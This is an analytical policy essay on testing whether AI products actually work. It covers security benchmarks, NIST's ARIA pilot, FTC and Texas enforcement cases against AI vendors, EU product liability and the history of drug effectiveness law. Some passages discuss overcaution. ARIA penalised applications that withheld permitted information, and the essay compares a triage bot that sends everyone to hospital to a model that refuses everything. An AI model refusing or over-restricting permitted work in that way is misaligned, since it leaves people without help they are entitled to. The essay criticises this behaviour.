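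The UK AI Security Institute's biology test covers general knowledge, the design of experiments and laboratory techniques. People with a PhD in biology score 40–50% on average. The institute first saw a model beat them in 2024, and says that the leading models have since far surpassed them. This is good evidence that the models know a lot of biology, and a drug company could learn as much from it as a security agency. In the United States, CAISI has published comparisons of Chinese and American models' capabilities. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, praises these comparisons. In October the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark made in partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) says the benchmark is meant to help agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry.

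The reply is correct for these fields, but they are a small part of what people use models for. A recruiter can learn very little from a model's score in biology or hacking about whether it can rank applicants.

Danger and usefulness also need different thresholds. If a model completes a difficult task in 10% of attempts, someone who can try 50 times and recognise a correct result has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one. A security agency would therefore count the model as able to do the task, even though it fails nine times out of ten for a customer who needs the right answer the first time. Security tests measure what a model can do at its best, but most buyers need to know how it usually performs.

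One defense of auditing only for harm is that developers already test usefulness because they want to sell their models. This argument is more convincing for general-purpose models than for hiring tools, because anyone can try a chatbot on their own work for an afternoon and see many of its mistakes, while an employer needs a year to learn whether a hiring score was right. Competition has also produced very capable models. But users can't easily spot errors in subjects they don't know, which are often the subjects they ask about, so they have to rely on published scores.

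### Do benchmarks measure what they claim?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers use to compare models. Its title usually names a broader ability than the tasks cover. For example, a set of a few hundred school maths problems may be called a test of "reasoning". Whether the score reflects reasoning is a question of construct validity, which the Uniform Guidelines also recognise in hiring tests.

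In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how benchmark designers defined the ability, chose the tasks and scored the answers. Only about 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Without those, a reader can't tell whether a model that scores 82% is better than one that scores 80% or was just luckier. The review shows that many scores are weaker evidence of the models' abilities than they appear, not that the models lack those abilities.

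*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that psychologists have long used. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other, and they should agree less with tests of other abilities. Two maths benchmarks that rank models almost identically pass the first check. But if a French grammar benchmark gives the same ranking, they fail the second, and all three may be measuring something more general, such as how much training the models had.

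### NIST's attempts to test real use

NIST has tried to test AI in conditions closer to everyday use through its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). Each application had to do at least one of three jobs: discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals or plan a trip. Each went through scripted prompts, red-teaming and "field testing", in which ordinary people used it for a task NIST had set, such as planning a meal to suit their own diet.

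Unlike most red-teaming, ARIA penalised excessive caution. According to NIST (2025), an application broke the rules if it released prohibited information or withheld permitted information, so one that refused to discuss television at all would have failed. Field testers also rated how helpful, accurate and complete the answers were, and said whether they would cook a suggested meal or take a suggested trip.

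The three kinds of testing could give very different results. One meal planner had a risk score of 6.3 out of 10 on the scripted prompts, which included questions about nut allergies and coeliac disease, but 3.4 with red-teamers and 2.8 with ordinary users. Most users probably didn't have a dietary problem that would expose its weaknesses. NIST's overall score for it was 6.3, the worst of the three, which is sensible for an application that could make someone ill.

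Scoring was difficult even for such simple jobs. In an early round, labellers couldn't decide in 111 of 741 judgements whether an application had broken the rules. The pilot was also small. A user may be satisfied with a recipe without knowing that it contains something she shouldn't eat. Nobody compared the applications with a cookbook or a travel website, so the pilot couldn't show whether using the applications improved anything.

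NIST has continued this work in 2026. In July NIST (2026) launched a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, and in September it published a manual for planning evaluations like ARIA. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), a draft from August, explains how an organisation can design tests around its own goals while also looking for harm. All of this is voluntary, but it shows that testing a use of AI for both function and harm is practical once somebody has specified the use.

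### The model and the product built on it

Suppose a company turns a general-purpose model into a medical chatbot. People describe their symptoms, and the chatbot tells them whether to go to hospital, see a doctor this week or stay at home. The chatbot has a single job, which the underlying model still lacks.

If 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 users need to go to hospital, a very cautious version that sends all 1,000 would get a perfect score on a harm test that counts only missed emergencies. It is the medical equivalent of a model that refuses everything, and 950 people would make a pointless trip. A better version sends 140 people, including 45 of the 50, which gives it a sensitivity of 90% and a positive predictive value of 32%. Whether that is good enough depends on what the users would have done otherwise. A telephone line staffed by nurses might send 48 of the 50 to hospital, while 30 might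 go if users decided for themselves.

Different organisations are in a position to answer different questions about it:

| What is tested | Who can test it | Harm | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | Developer or government institute | Does it help people make poisons? | How much medicine does it know? |
| Chatbot | Company that sells it | Does it miss more emergencies among women than men? | Does it send the right people to hospital? |
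| Chatbot in a health service | The health service | Do some patients give up on getting care? | Do patients do better than with the telephone line? |

Good results in the first row don't guarantee good results in the others. A model may perfectly answer exam questions that list the relevant symptoms of a heart attack, but a frightened user may leave out the most important symptom, and the chatbot then has to ask about it. The company's instructions can also change how the model behaves. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) explains that Microsoft's red team therefore attacks finished products as well as models.

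A regulator can require evidence from the company because the company has said what the chatbot is for. The FDA might also treat the chatbot as a medical device, since the exemption for decision-support software covers advice to professionals, not patients. The harder case is a person who types the same symptoms into an ordinary chatbot. If the developer advertises it for health questions, the developer could reasonably have to show that it works for that purpose. If the developer makes no such claim, millions of people may still use the chatbot that way without any company having promised them that the advice is right.

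## Checking function after sale: AI enforcement cases and the history of drug law

When no regulator checks whether an AI product works before it goes on sale, customers, consumer protection agencies and courts must deal with failures afterwards. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive and unfair business practices in the United States, has brought several cases about AI that allegedly didn't work. It usually acted years after the product came into use, and most of the companies could keep selling if they changed their advertising. American law once treated medicines similarly. From 1938 to 1962, a company had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, but not that it worked.

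### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans both deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026). The FTC also objects to performance claims that a company had no good evidence for when it made them, even if they later turn out to be true. A practice can be unfair even if the company made no claim. The statutory test, which appears in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, is whether the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. The vendor of the call-centre tool would therefore need evidence for its promise that high scorers will be good at the job. If it promised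 only "a modern interview experience", there would be no performance claim to check.

In theory, the evidence rule is a function test for every AI product whose maker advertises what it can do, but a company rarely has to produce the evidence unless the FTC investigates.

### Five cases about whether AI worked

The FTC brought four of these cases and the Texas attorney general brought the other.

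| Company | Claim or use | Evidence against it | Remedy | Time before action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | A "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | The company hadn't tested it against human lawyers | $193,000, a warning to subscribers, no such claims without evidence | About three years from 2021, the first year the warning covers |
| Workado | 98% accuracy at detecting AI-written text | About 53% on non-academic text | No unsupported accuracy claims; no payment | About two years, if the claim dates from GPT-4's release |
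| Pieces Technologies | Fewer than one severe error per 100,000 | Texas found the figure "likely inaccurate" | Five years of disclosures; no penalty | More than 5.4 million patient summaries |
| Evolv Technologies | Scanners detect all weapons and ignore harmless items | Missed knife; false alarms of up to 50% | Some schools could cancel contracts; no misleading claims | At least two and a half years |
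| Rite Aid | Facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters | Thousands of false matches; no accuracy tests | Five-year ban, deletion of images and algorithms | 11 years after first use |

All five companies settled, so no court weighed the evidence at trial. Most of the products are also older than today's leading models. A current model would do far better than DoNotPay's early service at drafting many legal documents, but a company would still need evidence to advertise it as a replacement for a lawyer.

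The FTC could challenge DoNotPay's main claim on the grounds that the company had allegedly never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. It didn't have to prove that the legal advice was bad. The FTC also alleged that the company had employed no lawyers to check the service's quality. DoNotPay separately claimed that one feature could find legal violations on a small business's website using only the customer's email address, which the FTC called false or misleading.

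Workado generalised from the wrong test set. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company had trained or fine-tuned its model to classify academic writing, while its customers mostly submitted marketing copy. The Federal Register notice gives the detector's accuracy on AI-generated text as 53%. An FTC official said the product "did no better than a coin toss", but that comparison also depends on how often the detector wrongly flagged human text. A detector that caught 53% of AI text and wrongly flagged only 2% of human text would be much better than a coin, which would flag half of each. Whatever that rate was, the evidence contradicts the 98% accuracy Workado advertised.

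The order also requires Workado to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim about how well a detector works. Buyers could then see which kinds of text the company had tested, and few rules for AI products require anything as useful to them.

Pieces sells software that summarises hospital patients' records for doctors. The Texas Attorney General investigated its claim of a "severe hallucination rate" below one per 100,000, and Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate applied to each summary, about 54 at most would contain a severe error. The claim would be very hard to verify, because showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one per 100,000 would require checking about 300,000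 randomly chosen summaries and finding no severe errors. At five minutes per summary, the check would take 25,000 hours.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure. It told The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that the settlement concerned only how it reported hallucinations and didn't mention safety, and that the industry had no common system for classifying such errors. The lack of a common system is a good reason to define "severe" before advertising a rate. Under the settlement, Pieces has to explain what its accuracy measures mean and how it calculates them, so hospitals can at least judge the method.

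Evolv Technologies (a different company from the Evolv that predicted which workers would quit) had scanners in more than 800 schools and had promised that they would cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, according to the FTC, its equipment missed a seven-inch knife that someone used to stab a student. After the school raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means the scanners flagged half of the people carrying nothing dangerous, a school with 1,000 students would have to stop about 500 every morning.

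The schools had reason to think that someone independent had checked the system, because Evolv advertised a sports security centre's report as the work of a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) describes the complaint's allegation that Evolv had helped design the experiment and worked with the centre to remove negative findings. The schools had commissioned no tests that could have exposed this, and the FTC acted 25 months after the stabbing.

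Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, hadn't promised shoppers anything about its facial recognition or told them about it, so the FTC brought an unfairness case. Rite Aid's first vendor had stated in its contract that it made no promises about accuracy, and Rite Aid allegedly never asked whether anyone had tested the product. The FTC reports that one person's picture triggered more than 900 alerts over five days in more than 130 stores, from New York to Seattle. The company's own alert records were enough to show that most of those alerts were wrong, without a validation study.

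Rite Aid's staff acted on facial recognition alerts, much as employers act on scores. They followed customers, searched them, ordered them out and called the police. The FTC alleged that false alerts were more likely in stores in plurality-Black and Asian communities, so its complaint covered both the harm and whether the system worked. According to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*, Rite Aid replied that this was a pilot in a limited number of stores and that it had ended the pilot before the investigation began. The FTC said the pilot ran in hundreds of stores for eight years.

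### Why these cases can't replace testing before sale

The remedies were mild. The FTC used to recover money for deceived customers by going directly to federal court, but Ferguson explains that the Supreme Court ended this practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). A company can still agree to pay in a settlement, as DoNotPay did, and slower legal routes to compensation remain. In the Evolv case, the FTC settled for letting some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Ferguson thought even this was on "the very edge of its authority", and Holyoak (2024), another commissioner, opposed it.

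Deception law also regulates what a company claims about its product, so the company can usually comply by changing the claim and leaving the product alone. Workado may keep selling a detector that recognises 53% of AI-written marketing copy if it stops claiming 98%. The new advert helps customers who read it, but it does little for a freelance writer whose client trusts the detector and accuses her of using AI.

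Enforcement may affect more companies than the few that settle. Breaching a final FTC order can carry a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, and other companies may test their products to avoid enforcement themselves. This effect is hard to measure because nobody can easily count the false claims that companies decided not to make. Rite Aid's case also shows that an agency can act against an organisation that uses AI carelessly, even if it has made no claims. But the FTC has to notice the problem first, and faulty scores are much harder to notice than a public accusation of shoplifting.

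### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has narrowed some AI enforcement but has not abandoned cases about false performance claims. In December 2025 the FTC withdrew its 2024 order against Rytr, which had banned the company from offering AI software that writes customer reviews. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the first result of a White House instruction to review all FTC orders and remove those that unduly burden AI innovation. The FTC decided that the software had legitimate uses and that the complaint hadn't shown anyone had published a fake review.

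That dispute was about what customers might do with the software and had little to do with whether it worked. In the same document, the FTC promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and cited DoNotPay as an example. It had also given final approval to the Workado order in August 2025.

In a newer case, Cox Media Group started selling "Active Listening" to small businesses in 2023, claiming that its AI could pick up relevant conversations from people's devices and use them to target adverts. The product allegedly didn't exist in the form advertised. PPC Land's *FTC orders Cox Media Group to pay $880,000 over fake AI listening* (2026) reports that the FTC announced settlements with Cox and two other firms in May 2026. The FTC (2026) finalised them in August, for a total of $930,000. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive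 Ad Targeting Claims* (2026), the agency said the service would have broken the law even if it had worked. A function audit would have exposed the false claim, but passing it wouldn't have made the eavesdropping acceptable.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that secretly steer their systems' answers. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) explains that hallucinations would not by themselves raise concerns under Section 5, because they result from technical limits rather than design decisions. A developer that promised 99% accuracy would presumably still need evidence, but one that made no promises would face little risk of FTC action over unintentional errors, even if many users believed them.

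In the proposal, the FTC (2026) also argues that Colorado's AI law appears to force companies to alter their models' outputs, and that federal law overrides it where the two conflict. The worry about lost accuracy has some basis, since a vendor can improve its impact ratio by replacing part of a working tool with random selection. But the argument depends on the original outputs being accurate. If a hiring tool's scores are close to random, changing them to reduce a disparity loses almost no accuracy.

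### EU product liability from 9 December

A revised EU directive will make it easier to sue over software that injures people. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI, except free open-source software developed outside a business. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the maker was careless.

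A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. For a product meant to prevent damage, courts must also consider whether it failed to do so, which brings function into a law about harm. If a scanner like Evolv's missed a knife at a German school and a student was injured with it, the student could cite the failure as evidence of a defect, even though the school bought the scanner. The maker could answer that no scanner catches everything, but that argument would be weaker if it had advertised otherwise.

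The directive also addresses the problem that outsiders can't see how software works. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Makers remain liable for updates under their control. Good validation records would help a company defend itself, so the rules give it a reason to test before anyone is hurt.

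However, the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, and damage to private property or data. A patient whose sepsis goes undetected might have a claim, but a rejected job applicant who lost only a salary would not. The European Commission had proposed a second directive to help people sue over other harms from AI, including discrimination in recruitment, but withdrew it in 2025.

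### The Idaho Medicaid case

Raji and colleagues argued that people often overlook existing remedies for AI that doesn't work. One of the clearest successes came from constitutional law. Idaho used a formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities on Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. When the state introduced a new version, many people's budgets fell sharply. The state at first refused to explain the calculation, saying it was a trade secret.

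In 2012 some of them sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, with help from the ACLU. The lawsuit forced the state to reveal the formula, which let experts examine the data behind it. The formula's makers had discarded most of that data. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. The state agreed in a settlement to develop a new method.

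The plaintiffs won because the formula worked badly. They didn't need to show discrimination, and nobody had sold them anything. But getting a ruling took four years, lawyers willing to represent about 4,000 people, and experts who could analyze a statistical model in detail. For part of that time, a court order protected the plaintiffs' budgets, which most people who challenge an algorithm can't count on.

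The constitutional argument also works only against governments, and mainly when they take away something a person is legally entitled to. An applicant can't use it against the call-centre company, because nobody has a constitutional right to a private job interview. Governments buy many predictive systems, so the precedent matters, but it doesn't apply to most commercial AI.

### How drug law added effectiveness to safety

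Before 1938, American drug law resembled the advertising law that now applies to most AI. A 1906 law banned false labels, but the Supreme Court decided in 1911 that the ban didn't cover false claims about curing disease. Congress banned those claims the following year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to defraud, so the law didn't reach sellers who sincerely believed that a useless medicine worked.

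In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent without testing the mixture, and more than 100 people died. The 1938 law that followed required companies to submit evidence of safety to the FDA before selling a new drug, but it didn't require separate proof of effectiveness. FDA reviewers sometimes considered effectiveness anyway for risky drugs, since they could hardly judge whether a risk was acceptable without knowing the drug's benefit to the patient.

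In 1962, Congress added an effectiveness requirement to drug law. A company now had to provide "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that its drug would do what the label claimed. The political pressure for this change came from thalidomide, which had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Thalidomide's problem was safety, though, and an FDA reviewer had already kept it off the American market under the 1938 law. Some senators had wanted an effectiveness rule for other reasons, including the high price of drugs with doubtful benefits, and the scandal gave Congress the chance to pass one.

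### How many existing drugs lacked proof

The 1962 rule also applied to drugs that had entered the market since 1938. In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review them, and expert panels examined about 16,500 claims for some 4,000 drugs. As the Supreme Court recounted in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), 70% of the claims lacked substantial evidence, and only 434 drugs were effective for every use their makers claimed.

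Many drugs were effective for at least one use, so fewer failed completely. By 1984, the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 not effective, and hadn't decided on the other 167. So about three in ten had not been shown to work for their claimed purpose, after years of legal sale. Some of those might have passed with better studies, because a lack of evidence doesn't prove that a drug is useless. Still, decades of use by doctors hadn't led to their removal from the market.

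The slow pace of the review is a warning for anyone who wants to apply a function test to products already in use. Companies fought the FDA's decisions in court, doctors had grown used to the drugs, and some drugs stayed on sale for two decades after Congress changed the law. The failure rate for old drugs is a poor guide to what share of AI tools would fail, but it shows that a large market can contain many ineffective products without buyers noticing.

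### Peltzman's case against the rule

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known argument against the 1962 rule. The number of new drug compounds sold in the United States had fallen from about 42 a year in 1951–62 to about 16 a year in 1963–70. Peltzman estimated from pre-1962 data that the number would have stayed close to the old average without the rule, so he attributed nearly the whole fall to it.

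A fall in the number of new drugs could still benefit patients if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman tested this mainly with market data, reasoning that if many drugs before 1962 had been ineffective, doctors would have discovered this and stopped prescribing them, and sales would have dropped. He found little sign of this and concluded that the rule had prevented little waste. He also found that the delay and reduced competition hurt patients a lot. He estimated that, overall, the rule was as bad for consumers as a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases.

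Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962 and had also fallen in other countries. In 1978, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that research productivity had fallen in both countries, but considerably more in the United States. This suggests that the rule caused part of the decline, but less than Peltzman claimed. Defenders of the rule also said that the number of important new drugs had fallen much less than the total, which included many minor variations on existing drugs.

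The objection most relevant to AI is that sales are poor evidence of whether a drug works. Patients often recover without treatment, so a doctor who prescribes a useless pill will see many of them get better, and sales can stay high. The National Academy's panels looked at studies instead of sales and found many more unproven drugs than Peltzman's method implied. An employer that hires applicants with high AI scores is in the same position as the doctor. It sees that most of them do acceptable work and has no reason to suspect that picking applicants at random would have worked as well.

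Peltzman's estimate of the costs is harder to dismiss. Patients die waiting for good drugs, and a regulator gets more blame for approving a bad product than for delaying a useful one. Anyone who proposes function tests for AI has to expect some of the same losses.

### Dietary supplements kept the older approach

Congress made a different choice for dietary supplements. Under a 1994 law, companies can sell vitamins, herbs and similar products without first proving to the FDA that they work. They can't claim that a product treats a disease, but they can say that it "supports memory" if they have evidence on file and print a notice that the FDA hasn't evaluated the claim. The main check on those claims comes after sale, much of it from the FTC.

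Prevagen, a supplement for memory, went on sale in 2007. A 218-person trial run by its maker found no significant advantage over a placebo for the group as a whole. The FTC and New York's attorney general sued in 2017. In December 2024, 17 years after the launch, a court ordered the company to stop claiming that the product improves memory. As in the Workado case, deception law eventually corrected the advertising, but the company may still sell the capsules.

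### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Drugs and AI tools are most alike in that users can't judge from experience whether a pill or a sepsis alert works. The shortage of trials of AI tools also looks a lot like the shortage of good drug trials before 1962, when companies could sell drugs without them.

Drug law also offers an answer to the objection that a general-purpose model has no stated use. The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, and the company may promote it only for those. Doctors can still prescribe it for others using their own judgement. A regulator could require evidence that a model works for each use its developer or vendor advertises, without testing everything the model can do.

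But a drug stays the same for decades, while a vendor may replace its model several times a year. A drug-style approval would either go out of date quickly or discourage improvements, which would increase the costs Peltzman described. Approval would have to cover a range of permitted changes and require follow-up tests after each one.

The effects of software also depend more on where it is used. A drug can work differently in different patients, but the molecule does much the same thing in one state as in another. Epic's original sepsis model did much better in some hospitals than in others in the same network. A national trial could have found a respectable average and still misled the hospitals where the model did worst, so each hospital would also have to check its own results. FDA clearance of AI devices mostly depends on comparison with an earlier product, so it doesn't show whether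 a device will work at a particular hospital either.

The last difference between drugs and AI systems is who suffers when they don't work. A patient who takes an ineffective drug has usually agreed to take it, and she can ask her doctor for another if she doesn't get better. A shopper in Rite Aid didn't choose the store's facial recognition software, so she can't switch to a better product or complain about advertising she never saw. Protecting patients was reason enough to require proof that a drug works before it is sold, and people who never bought the software have even fewer ways to protect themselves.
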